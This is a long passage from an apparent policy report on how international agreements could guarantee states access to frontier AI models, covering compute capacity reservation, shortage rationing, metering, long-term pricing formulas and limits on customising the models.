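A state that expects a universal halt, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, should insist that the permitted lag be measured in days rather than points. If the limit were 30 days, the lag would end 30 days after the last new model reached its first customer, because the recipient would then have that model and nothing newer would follow. A 7-point limit would let the provider keep the recipient 7 points behind permanently, since the frontier would no longer move.

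The halt would also bind open-weight developers, so the best free open-weight models would stop improving. If they were three months behind when the halt began, they would stay three months behind, and the guaranteed model would keep its lead over them for as long as the agreement lasted. On capability, accepting an access guarantee would then be much safer than it is while everyone is racing.

That depends on the halt covering further training of existing models. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more computing used in the later stages of training, and it improved on K3 in every type of task Moonshot reported. If a treaty banned only new models built from scratch, open-weight developers could keep improving the old ones, and the floor would keep rising for some time.

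A halt on development would make the companies' unreleased models more important. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a much stronger model in-house on the day of the halt, it would remain the most capable because no later model would replace it. The treaty would need a rule on whether anyone may use it. If the provider's government could use it and the recipient couldn't, the recipient would be permanently behind, however few days of lag its access clause allowed.

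## How can capacity be guaranteed when computing power is scarce?

A state with a right to the newest model could still get little use from it if the provider is using its chips to serve other customers or train its next model. The state can't stockpile inference for such times.

SpaceX develops the Grok models and also rents computing power to rival AI companies, so it competes with those companies for chips. According to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), the rentals bring in more than half its revenue, and Elon Musk has sidelined some in-house projects. A Chinese market brief, JRJ's *SemiAnalysis Says Nvidia Rental Contract Prices Fell 10% in November* (2026), reports that in early December SpaceX was urgently looking for chips to rent to serve Grok's users, so that it could reserve the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training.

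### Is computing power still scarce?

Supply is growing fast, but demand has probably been growing faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it mixes large and small models. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. That same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as outstripping supply.

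Memory chips are also scarce. Android Authority reported in December that, according to the market researcher IDC, AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available memory capacity. New data centres add capacity slowly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large site takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

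Yet chip rents have started to fall. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in November from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic is also giving up about 50,000 older chips. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres may free up more. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Musk replies that only clusters below roughly 5,000 chips are getting cheaper, and that rents for large, fast ones are still rising. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out chips, but the two kinds of cluster do serve different customers.

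A few weeks of lower chip rental prices suggest that scarcity comes and goes, though they don't prove that the shortage is over. A recipient should therefore try to buy its guarantee of capacity while chips are cheap.

### What customers can buy now

Ordinary subscribers get a rate limit, which the provider can change. OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap for ChatGPT Plus customers using its Work and Codex tools earlier in the summer, then restored it in late August, according to *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that collects user complaints. Malta obtained a free year of Plus for its citizens. If the cap applied to them too, their subscriptions became a little less useful without OpenAI breaking any published term.

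Anthropic has also changed its limits. In May it raised weekly limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, by 50% in a promotion that it extended four times. It then announced a permanent increase of 25% over the original limits from mid-September. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* points out that this was a 17% cut from what customers had got used to. Anthropic told customers that the end of the promotion would bring "no change to your plan or billing", so they would get less for the same price. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 joined the more expensive subscriptions in July, those customers could use it for only about half their normal limits. Anthropic attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand.

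These companies may have a legitimate reason to limit usage. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while automated work can multiply usage almost without limit. A provider that sold unlimited use at a flat price would risk losing money on a few very heavy users. But a state can't plan a tax service around a usage limit that changes every month.

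Businesses can pay for more reliable access. In 2025, Anthropic's Priority Tier let customers commit to a volume of tokens per minute for one to twelve months. Requests within that volume went ahead of ordinary traffic, and the rest joined the normal queue. Anthropic targeted 99.5% uptime, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. OpenAI's Scale Tier sold reserved throughput in blocks of tokens per minute and committed to 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime.

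Cloud companies usually compensate for downtime with service credits, deducted from the month's bill. A common scale is 10% off when uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% off below 99%. The hypothetical state of 10 million people pays about $27 million a month, so a one-day outage would earn it a $6.75 million credit, much more than the $1.2 million of benefit it lost that day. But the credit stays the same however long the outage lasts, and after about five and a half days it no longer covers the loss. Credits therefore work well for ordinary breakdowns but not for a long shortage. Uptime is also the wrong measure in a shortage, because a service can count as "up" even while its rate limits block a third of a customer's requests.

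The largest buyers commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. Parekh reported in October that Anthropic ends the discount when a customer reaches the usage limit in its contract, so the customer must renegotiate or pay more. A state would be most likely to exceed its limit during an epidemic or a cyberattack, which is a bad time to negotiate, so it should agree in advance on terms for a temporary surge in usage.

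The largest customers can rent a whole cluster. Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month in total from December 2026, while Google pays $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029 (ITHome, *Musk Discusses SpaceX's Compute Rentals Again*, 2026). Parekh says either side can end such leases on 90 days' notice, though in Anthropic's case only from early 2027.

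A provider could promise a recipient state ten years of capacity while renting some of the chips from a competitor that can take them back on three months' notice. The agreement should therefore require the provider to own enough capacity to meet its guarantees, or to lease it for at least as long as the notice it owes the recipient.

### How many chips would the example state need?

The state uses 100 billion tokens a day, an average of 1.16 million a second. Use varies through the day because most people work and ask questions at similar hours. If the peak is three times the average, the provider has to serve about 3.5 million tokens a second.

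Published serving speeds give a rough idea of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That figure counts output only, while the state's 100 billion includes both. The earlier price of $9 per million assumed equal parts, so the calculation is:

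1. Half of 1.16 million is about 580,000 output tokens a second, which needs 1.45 racks.
2. Frontier models are more expensive to run than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's guesses about prices and profit margins imply that GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve, which raises the total to 5.4 racks.
3. Epoch AI's speed for a full rack is an extrapolation from smaller experiments and may be optimistic. Doubling the total to allow for this and for breakdowns gives 10.9 racks, or about **780 chips** for average use.
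4. Three times as many, or about **2,340 chips**, would cover the peak.

This is probably an overestimate, since real requests contain much more input than output and chips process input faster than they generate output. With Epoch AI's mix of eight parts input to one part output, the peak would take about 520 chips. If every request included 128,000 tokens of documents, it would take about 1,400.

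Even a state that needed 2,340 chips would use less than 0.1% of the about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX is more than 150 times the cost of renting that many chips. The global shortage is therefore not a plausible reason for a provider to refuse to reserve capacity for a single small country.

A treaty with many recipients would be harder to supply. States with a combined population of one billion would need about 234,000 chips at the same level of use, or 7% of that stock. If their use then grew tenfold in a year while supply grew 3.4 times, they would need about 20%.

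Growth also makes a fixed number of tokens an inadequate guarantee. If a state's use grows as fast as the world's, reserving exactly what it needs this year would give it only a tenth of what it needs next year. Reserving a percentage of the provider's total capacity would be better, but at those growth rates it would still cover only about a third of the state's demand after a year. The state also needs an option to order more, and it should expect to give about two years' notice if the provider has to build a data centre.

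### Reserving for the peak or the average

Reserving enough chips for peak demand means paying for some that are idle most of the day. Suppose the state's peak lasts four hours and use runs at 60% of the average for the other twenty. With only 780 chips, the provider would have to turn away or delay a third of the day's work, worth about $400,000 to the state at the earlier figure of $12 per million tokens. The 1,560 extra chips needed for the peak would cost about $410,000 a day at $11 an hour each, so on these numbers reserving them isn't quite worth it.

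Covering the peak becomes worthwhile if other customers can use the extra chips in the quiet hours. If the provider rents them out for twenty hours a day at half the normal rate, it recovers about $170,000, and the cost of covering the peak falls to about $240,000, well below the $400,000 benefit. The contract should let the provider resell unused capacity, as long as the state can get it back within minutes. Batch jobs with no urgent deadline and customers in distant time zones would suit this arrangement.

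Moving work to quieter hours is cheaper still. In this example, the 780 chips have just enough spare capacity in those hours to do all the work the state couldn't do at the peak. A patient's question can't wait until midnight, but summarising a ministry's archive can. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic already encourages customers to use its models off-peak and has cut quotas at busy times. A sensible state would reserve somewhat more than its average use, hold a right to buy extra at the peak, and give its agencies a reason to run heavy jobs at night.

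Rent is only an estimate of what idle capacity costs the provider. Reserving for the peak sets aside enough capacity to serve 300 billion tokens a day, of which the state uses 100 billion. In a severe shortage, when other customers would buy the remaining 200 billion at $9 per million, the provider would lose $1.8 million a day in sales. In a glut it would lose almost nothing. The cost of honouring the same clause can therefore vary greatly from year to year, and it is highest during the shortages that worry the recipient.

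In return for guaranteeing capacity, providers will probably ask for take-or-pay terms, which oblige a customer to pay for a minimum volume whether or not it uses it. This is reasonable, because nobody knows how many citizens will use a national service. But the minimum should start low and rise as use grows. If the state had to pay for 80% of its expected use and used only 50%, it would pay $720,000 a day for a service worth $600,000. The obligation should also lapse when a free open-weight model catches up with the guaranteed one.

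A recipient could reduce its losses by transferring unused capacity to another recipient. Providers would dislike this because it could undercut their sales, and they would reasonably insist on vetting the new users. Limiting transfers to states in the same agreement would deal with most of the security problem.

### What COVAX got for its contracts

The vaccine shortage of 2021 is the best recent test of a promise to supply something scarce. The World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about 1 billion by mid-January 2022.

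At first, COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine at low cost. By late March 2021 the company had supplied 28 million doses, and COVAX was expecting up to 90 million more in March and April. Then infections surged in India and the government held doses back for its own population. Serum didn't resume shipments to COVAX until late November.

COVAX also struggled because rich countries had ordered earlier and often paid more, so much of the output was already claimed when it came to buy. A state with an access guarantee could face the same problem if the provider sold reserved capacity to banks and software companies first and offered the state whatever remained.

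Even the European Union, a powerful buyer, found its vaccine contract with AstraZeneca hard to enforce. The company had promised its "best reasonable efforts", and the European Commission went to court when deliveries fell short. The Commission wanted 120 million doses by the end of June 2021, but a Brussels court ordered 80.2 million by late September. The case may have improved deliveries, but a ruling after months of shortage isn't much use for a service that people need every hour. An AI contract should specify a quantity instead of efforts, and set the penalty for falling short in advance.

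COVAX's dependence on one country should worry states that are promised AI access. Roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so an American decision to reserve capacity for domestic users would affect most suppliers at once.

A vaccine dose that arrives six months late still protects somebody, but an answer that a hospital needed from an AI model in June is useless in December. But a fair rule is much easier to apply to computing power than it was to vaccine shipments, because a provider can move capacity between customers in seconds and divide it as finely as it likes, for example by cutting everyone's share by a tenth.

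### Sharing a shortage

The basic rule should be equal percentage cuts. If the provider can serve only 80% of what it has promised, every customer with reserved capacity, in any country, loses 20%. The state's allowance would fall from 100 billion tokens a day to 80 billion.

When computing power is scarce, cuts to customers' supply have to be based on the volume in their contracts. If cuts were based on the volume customers request, they would all request too much. If cuts were based on last month's use, customers would waste tokens to keep their allowance high.

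Some uses deserve protection, such as emergency services, hospitals and cyber defence. Other users then have to take a larger cut:

**cut for other users = overall shortage ÷ (1 − protected share)**

If computing power falls 20% short and a tenth of all use is protected, unprotected users lose about 22% of their usual capacity, and they lose 40% if half of all use is protected. Every government will be tempted to call its whole administration essential, so the agreement should cap the protected share at perhaps 10% and apply the same cap to customers in the provider's own country.

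Even if the provider promises the recipient no lower priority than domestic customers, it could still favour itself. American law on the sale of goods requires a seller in certain kinds of shortage to allocate supplies fairly among its customers, but allows it to count its own manufacturing needs. That law probably doesn't cover AI services, but a provider could make a similar argument for its training runs. The recipient should insist that, before reducing the recipient's access, the provider cut its own training and research by at least the same percentage. Pausing a large training run is expensive, but developers save their progress regularly and can resume later.

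A provider also shouldn't be able to cut a recipient's guaranteed capacity while giving capacity away to attract new customers. In May 2026, while Anthropic was tightening limits, OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of free Codex use. Such offers are an ordinary way to win customers, but they add to the shortage.

Home governments will want an exception for a military emergency. They could have one if it is short and they compensate the recipient for the lost capacity, as with a security suspension.

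### Measuring what was delivered

A capacity guarantee depends on a meter that both sides trust. Tokens are the obvious unit, but some take far more computing power than others. According to Epoch AI's figures, the same chips produce 40 times as many output tokens when requests contain 8,000 input tokens as when they contain 128,000. Counting input tokens as well reduces the difference to about threefold. The contract should therefore set an allowance that covers both, with a fixed weight for each. It should also provide for a larger allowance when a new model splits the same text into more tokens, because otherwise the upgrade would reduce the state's capacity.

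The guarantee also needs a minimum speed, because otherwise the provider could deliver the full daily volume of tokens so slowly that people gave up waiting. Epoch AI uses 35 output tokens a second for each user as a rough minimum for acceptable service.

The state shouldn't rely on the provider's meter alone. The AI Downside collected complaints in August about usage meters that jumped when the customer had sent nothing. If the state sends its traffic through its own gateway, it can count tokens and refused requests and measure delays itself. An auditor would still have to check that domestic customers' capacity was cut equally, because the state can't see inside the data centre.

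Finally, the state should test the reserve before it needs it, because a provider that can't deliver under normal conditions won't deliver in a crisis. A few times a year, without warning, the state could run its service at the full peak rate for an hour. Each test would use about 12.5 billion tokens and cost roughly $110,000 at $9 per million.

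## How should the price be set over many years?

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. But a new frontier model can cost more than the one it replaces, and may use more tokens to do the same job. A state signing a ten-year guarantee wants to benefit from falling prices without paying for every price increase at the frontier.

### What the leading models cost

OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their best models on general sale. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices. Each model is 20% cheaper than its predecessor. OpenAI's mid-range model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs a quarter as much as Astra.

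Over a longer period, frontier prices have fallen and then risen. A million tokens of input plus a million of output cost $90 on GPT-4 in 2023 and $15.75 on GPT-5.2 in March 2026. The price rose to $60 with GPT-6 Astra in September, then fell to $48 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Mythos Preview cost over $120 on the same measure, more than twice as much as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

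The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much more steadily. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. But the cost of running the benchmarks on each new model stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Prices per token have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that these prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

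The newest figures come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses on Ramp's platform were paying 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March. Providers had cut some prices, but customers had also moved to cheaper models, so the price of frontier models fell by less than that.

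Tokens per task are harder to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 coding problems. Agents working alone used about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, largely because they reread their growing history at every step. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the total cost of eight models on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash was 78% cheaper than GPT-5.2 by list price but cost 22% more overall, because it wrote far more reasoning before answering.

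A new model may use more or fewer tokens per task than the one it replaces. Tunguz, a venture investor, lists three upgrades that cut tokens per task by 25% to 76% and one that raised them by 47%. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that it trained the model to finish tasks in fewer tokens. A ten-year contract has to work whether token use rises or falls.

### The example state's bill

The hypothetical state of 10 million people uses 100 billion tokens a day. The earlier calculations used the early-2025 price of $9 per million tokens, but $5 is a reasonable assumption at today's list prices. The state would pay about that much if it sent a quarter of its tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra and the rest to Sol, with eight input tokens for every output token. Its bill would then be $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year ($18 per person).

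The state might well pay less. Ramp's customers pay about a seventh of that price, partly because they use cheaper models. Providers also give large discounts on cached input, which is input they have recently processed. A tax office that sends the same rulebook with every request would use this discount constantly. But the state's use could grow quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month.

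Suppose a treaty caps the price at $5 per million tokens and the market price halves every year. After one year the market price is $2.50, too low for the cap to matter. After four years it is 31 cents, and the provider could charge sixteen times that without breaking the agreement. A cap still allows the state to pay less as the market price falls. If the treaty instead fixes the price at $5, the state pays $913 million over five years for service that would have cost $354 million at market prices.

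A cap per token also fails to control the cost of the work itself:

**cost of a task = price per token × tokens per task**

If a new model uses three times as many tokens per task, the state's bill for the same work rises to $1.5 million a day, or $548 million a year, although the provider has kept its promise. Even if the new model cost only $2.50 per million tokens, the bill would be $750,000 a day, 50% more than before.

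Something similar, though milder, has already happened. Anthropic kept the price of Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 for input and $25 for output, the same as Opus 4.6, but changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, studied more than a million requests from customers who switched and found that equivalent text took up 32% to 45% more tokens on the new model. Bills rose by 12% to 27% on prompts above 2,000 tokens, where the discount for cached input absorbed some of the increase. Anthropic had disclosed the change and said it improved how the model processes text, but a cap on the price per token would not have prevented the higher bills.

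### Four pricing rules

The treaty could cap the price per token, give the state a fixed discount from the provider's list price, or have the state pay the provider's costs plus a percentage. It could also tie the price to an index, a published or agreed measure, so that the price rises and falls automatically. The table applies these rules to the example state, with every contract starting at $500,000 a day and the amount of work unchanged. In the last two columns, this provider is the only one that changes anything.

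| Pricing rule | Prices and costs halve across the industry | The provider doubles its list price but its costs don't change | The provider's new model uses three times the tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $5 per million tokens | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Fixed discount from list price | $250,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost plus a percentage | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
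| Index of rivals' price per completed task | $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The discount is the easiest rule to check, and it passes on price cuts at once. A state using only Fable models would have saved 20% on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. But the recipient also pays for every increase, and the provider decides what the list price covers. OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. Its Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, while jobs that can wait up to eight hours get 40% off. A provider could keep the standard price unchanged and let the standard service get slower. OpenAI also adds 10% for processing in a chosen region, which would cost the example state another $50,000 a day.

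If the price is cost plus a percentage, the recipient pays for the provider's inefficiency. With a margin of 20% of costs, a provider that halves its costs also halves its profit on the contract, so it has little reason to try. A margin fixed in cents per million tokens would mostly solve that. The accounting is a bigger problem, because the provider would have to disclose its costs and agree with the recipient on how much of each training run, failed experiment and half-empty data centre to charge to the contract. The provider knows far more than the recipient about what that share should be.

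The index does best in the table, but it moves the risk to the provider. If the new model costs three times as much to serve, the provider loses $1 million a day compared with charging by the token. The provider could reasonably ask to keep supplying the old model until the new one is cheap enough to run.

### What should the index measure?

An index of token prices is the simplest kind, but the obvious ones measure what customers spend, so they fall when customers switch to cheaper models. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data fell from about $2.07 per million tokens in May 2026 to $0.97 at the end of August, driven by cheaper open-weight models. A contract tied to that index would have cut the example state's bill to about $234,000 a day in a single summer, even if the provider's model had not become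 cheaper to run, so no provider should sign one. An index based on a fixed basket of models would be fairer.

Chip rental prices follow the provider's costs more closely. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily index of rents for Nvidia's H100 chip in May 2025, using 3.5 million price records. But such an index doesn't capture improvements in what a chip can do. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Under a chip index, the provider would keep most of the difference. The recipient would also pay more in a shortage, which is when it most wants protection.

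An index could track the price of a completed task, which is what the recipient actually buys. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that she would "love" to get away from counting tokens, and that she wants business customers to pay only for completed work. A state could keep a private set of several hundred typical tasks, such as checking a benefits claim or summarising a court file, and run them every quarter on three competing services. The contract price would rise or fall with the average cost of a task completed to an agreed standard.

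Token use varies even when the model and the task stay the same. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, with differences of up to thirtyfold. The state would therefore need to run each job several times and average the results. The two sides would also argue over what counts as a completed job, since lenient marking makes every service look cheaper. An independent tester should mark the answers without knowing which model produced them.

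The result also depends on the recipient's language, because some languages need more tokens for the same text, and on the model's tokenizer. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that one model's tokenizer produced twice as many tokens as OpenAI's for the same prompts. Pricing by the job accounts for both differences if the test jobs are in the languages the state uses.

### How gas contracts handle it

Gas buyers and sellers have faced a similar problem for decades, because they sign twenty-year contracts without knowing what gas will be worth. They usually agree on a formula instead of a fixed price. In Asia the formula often links the gas price to the price of crude oil, while European contracts increasingly use the price at a gas hub, where many companies trade gas.

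Linking the price to oil made sense when buyers could burn oil instead. Inside Energy & Environment's *Pricing Complexity and Predictable Disputes* (2014) explains that a contract might use coal prices for the competing fuel in power stations and fuel oil prices for the competing fuel in industry. For AI, the competitor is whatever the recipient could use instead, so the index should include the price of at least one open-weight model run by an independent company. The guaranteed model could start at a higher price because it is better, and its price could then fall as the alternative's does.

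A price formula can stop fitting the market. According to Baker Botts' *The Law Of War* (2026), the Dubai crude price used in many Asian gas contracts rose 76% after the conflict with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Buyers whose formula followed it faced much higher gas prices because oil had risen. Linking the formula to gas hub prices would not have protected them, since European gas nearly doubled. An index ties a contract to a benchmark that can itself rise sharply, so a recipient needs a ceiling on how far the index can raise its bill in any one year.

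Long gas contracts also let either side ask for a price review, and European ones have routinely done so since the 1960s, according to Ason's *Price Reviews*. Ason's *International Gas Contracts* (2022) reports that European contracts usually allow a review after a substantial change in the buyer's market, while Asian ones allow it at set dates, recently every four or five years. If negotiation fails, the dispute can go to arbitrators, though some Asian contracts only require the two sides to meet and discuss the price.

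These reviews can change a great deal. European buyers used them to replace oil links with hub prices, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The transformation of the global gas industry* notes that the major suppliers largely accepted the change. But the gas timetable is too slow for AI. If token prices halve every year, a state that waits five years for a review will end up paying 32 times the market price. Letting a change in the market trigger a review isn't enough by itself either, because arbitrators tend to want proof that the change will last. By the time the state has that proof, it may be two models out of date.

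An AI agreement could adjust the price every quarter using the task index and review the index once a year. Either side could ask for an earlier review if the contract price stayed more than 25% away from comparable offers for two quarters. Ason warns that many clauses in gas contracts give arbitrators almost no guidance beyond asking for a fair revision. The AI agreement should specify the data arbitrators must use and limit how far they can move the price. Their decision should apply from the date of the request, so the party benefiting from the old price gains nothing by delaying the case.

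### When "the best price" isn't

A most-favoured-nation clause gives the recipient any lower price that a comparable customer negotiates. This is attractive because the recipient doesn't need to forecast anything.

It is hard to decide which customers are comparable. A bank that prepays for three years and runs its jobs at night costs less to serve than a ministry that wants instant answers at peak hours. A provider would also want to exclude the discount it gives its home government. The comparison should at least include every other recipient state and any government buying a similar volume.

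A provider can lower one customer's real price without changing its official one. It could pay a rebate later, add free cloud storage, or invest in the customer's start-ups. It could also sell nearly the same model under another name. OpenAI already lists a legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra as a separate product, at the same price as the ordinary model, and GPT-6 Cyber at twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to avoid a pricing clause, but a clause tied to the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" would not cover a discounted version sold under a longer name. The comparison should use the price of a completed task, net of all rebates and free extras. An auditor would need to see the other customers' contracts in confidence, since the UAE's equal-terms clause shows that a recipient can do little with such a promise when the rival deal has secret side letters.

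Even when the provider honours it, a most-favoured-nation clause can raise prices for other buyers. Suppose ten states, each the size of the one in the example, have such a clause and pay $5 per million tokens. A hospital network offers to buy 50 billion tokens a day at $4 per million. The sale would bring in $200,000 a day, but the provider would then have to cut its price to the ten states and lose $1 million a day. The provider will refuse the offer, although serving the hospitals at $4 might have been profitable.

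American drug pricing suggests that sellers behave this way. A 1990 law required manufacturers to give Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, rebates that reflected the best price they offered most other buyers. The Congressional Budget Office later found that the average best discount to private buyers fell from more than 36% in 1991 to 19% in 1994. While Medicaid paid less, the hospitals and insurers that had been getting the largest discounts paid more.

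The Trump administration has tried the same idea between countries. In July 2025 it told 17 drug companies to match the lower prices they charged abroad, and 16 had reached agreements by mid-January 2026, starting with Pfizer. The companies promised to charge Medicaid prices in line with those in other rich countries and got relief from threatened tariffs. Most of the terms are confidential, so outsiders can't easily work out what the government saved.

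Prices abroad began to rise too. Eli Lilly raised the British list price of its weight-loss drug Mounjaro by up to 170% in September 2025, saying that it wanted more even prices among developed countries. The increase applied to private buyers, not the National Health Service. In December the British government agreed to pay 25% more for new medicines, as part of a deal that spared its drug exports from American tariffs. Tariffs were clearly much of the reason for that agreement. Still, an AI provider facing dozens of these clauses would have the same reason as Eli Lilly to raise its lowest prices, which its poorest customers would pay.

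The administration's definition of "comparable" partly solves this problem. Its target was the lowest price in any OECD country with at least 60% of US income per head, which excluded poorer countries' prices. An AI clause should also exclude them, so that a rich recipient can't claim a price meant for a poor one.

### Who pays when the recipient can't?

At $18 per person, the example state would pay about 0.04% of its national income if income per head were $50,000, but 0.7% if it were $2,500. The poorer country would struggle to justify that expense while its clinics lacked medicine.

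Drug companies often charge poorer countries less. When Gilead sold its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi for $84,000 a course in the United States, it charged Egypt about $900. An AI provider could tie its price to a state's income per person, but never charge less than it costs to serve the model. A sliding scale would work better than fixed income bands, because with bands a state's bill could double when its income rose by a few dollars. The provider would also have to stop buyers in rich countries from routing their requests through cheap accounts in poor ones, which is easier than stopping the resale of drugs.

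Suppose serving costs $1.50 per million tokens and the poorer state pays that instead of the $5 commercial price. Its bill falls from $500,000 to $150,000 a day. If the provider's chips would otherwise sit idle, it loses nothing. In a shortage, it gives up $350,000 a day in sales to others. Charging a richer state of the same size $8.50 would not recover that money, because that state would buy at the commercial price instead. The discount for poor states therefore has to come out of the provider's profits or a public budget.

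The home government is the obvious candidate to pay the subsidy, since its public benefits when other states stay out of frontier development. Covering the missing $3.50 per million tokens would cost it about $128 million a year for one such state, and about $12.8 billion a year for poor recipients with a combined population of one billion. It should pay a fixed amount per completed task and adjust that amount with the same index. If it instead covered 70% of whatever the provider charged, the provider could raise its price and the recipient would pay only 30% of the increase. The subsidy should also be funded for several years at a time, because legislators could end an annually funded one in any year's budget.

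Export credit is easier for a home government to offer, but it moves the cost into the future. A public agency lends the recipient money to buy from the exporter, and the recipient repays it with interest. If the recipient defaults, the home government's taxpayers bear the loss. If the example state borrowed its first year's bill at 5% over seven years, it would repay about $32 million a year, or $221 million in all. In the seventh year it would still be paying $32 million for the first year's service, although if prices had halved every year, the same volume of new service would by then cost less than $3 million. Such loans make sense for a data centre or a power line that will still be working when the last payment falls due, but not for tokens, which are used up long before then.

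## What may the recipient change in the model?

Some states want their own model more to control how it behaves than for its capability. The UAE has tried for years to develop models that are proficient in Arabic and reflect its culture and values, according to Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). A state that agrees not to build frontier models will therefore want the right to adapt the provider's model.

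### Six levels of control

| Level | What the state can change | What it can't change | Main cost | Available for the newest models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions sent with each request | Language, tone, which topics a service discusses | Underlying knowledge and skill | Extra input tokens | Yes |
| Connected national data | The documents the model can consult | How it reasons and what it refuses | Keeping the data current | Yes |
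| Filters around the model | Which requests and replies get through | The quality of the replies | Blocking harmless requests by mistake | States can add filters; only vetted users get looser ones |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Style, specialised tasks, some refusals | Most underlying ability | Preparing examples and testing the result | Rarely |
| Deeper training by the provider | Dialects, specialist knowledge, refusals | Anything the provider won't agree to | The provider's engineers | By private agreement |
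| Possession of the weights | Almost anything, including safeguards | The original training | Chips, engineers, security | Only if the model is open-weight |

Instructions are easy to write. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) shows how a developer could get a chatbot to answer questions about mathematics and decline one about a presidential election by putting a few sample questions and answers before every request. But long instructions cost more. If the 2 million users in the hypothetical state of 10 million people each send 20 requests a day, and every request carries 2,000 tokens of national instructions, that adds 80 billion tokens a day to the 100 billion the state already uses. At current list prices, the extra input would cost about $280,000 a day, although the discount for cached input should remove most of that.

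Connected data suits information that changes often. Software searches a government database for relevant passages and adds them to the request, so a benefits rule that changes on Monday can appear in Tuesday's answers without retraining the model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, on general sale since 18 November, accepts about a million tokens and can call outside software, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Instructions and connected data may well be enough for a tax office.

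Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, as Google Cloud explains, and it can help a lot. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* quotes a telecommunications customer that saw a 73% increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses. But this is a testimonial in a sales announcement about a small model from 2024, and a much stronger model may gain less.

### The newest models are the hardest to tune

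OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to its timetable, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Its GPT-5 models were not on the public list of tunable models in April, according to a reply reproduced in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026). Developers discussing the closure in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wondered whether newer models follow instructions well enough to need less tuning, or whether OpenAI just needs the chips.

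The other leading providers offer little more. *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the models that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can tune. In July 2026 the only Anthropic model on the list was Claude 3 Haiku. Google made tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, but its launch notes for the Gemini 4 models don't mention tuning.

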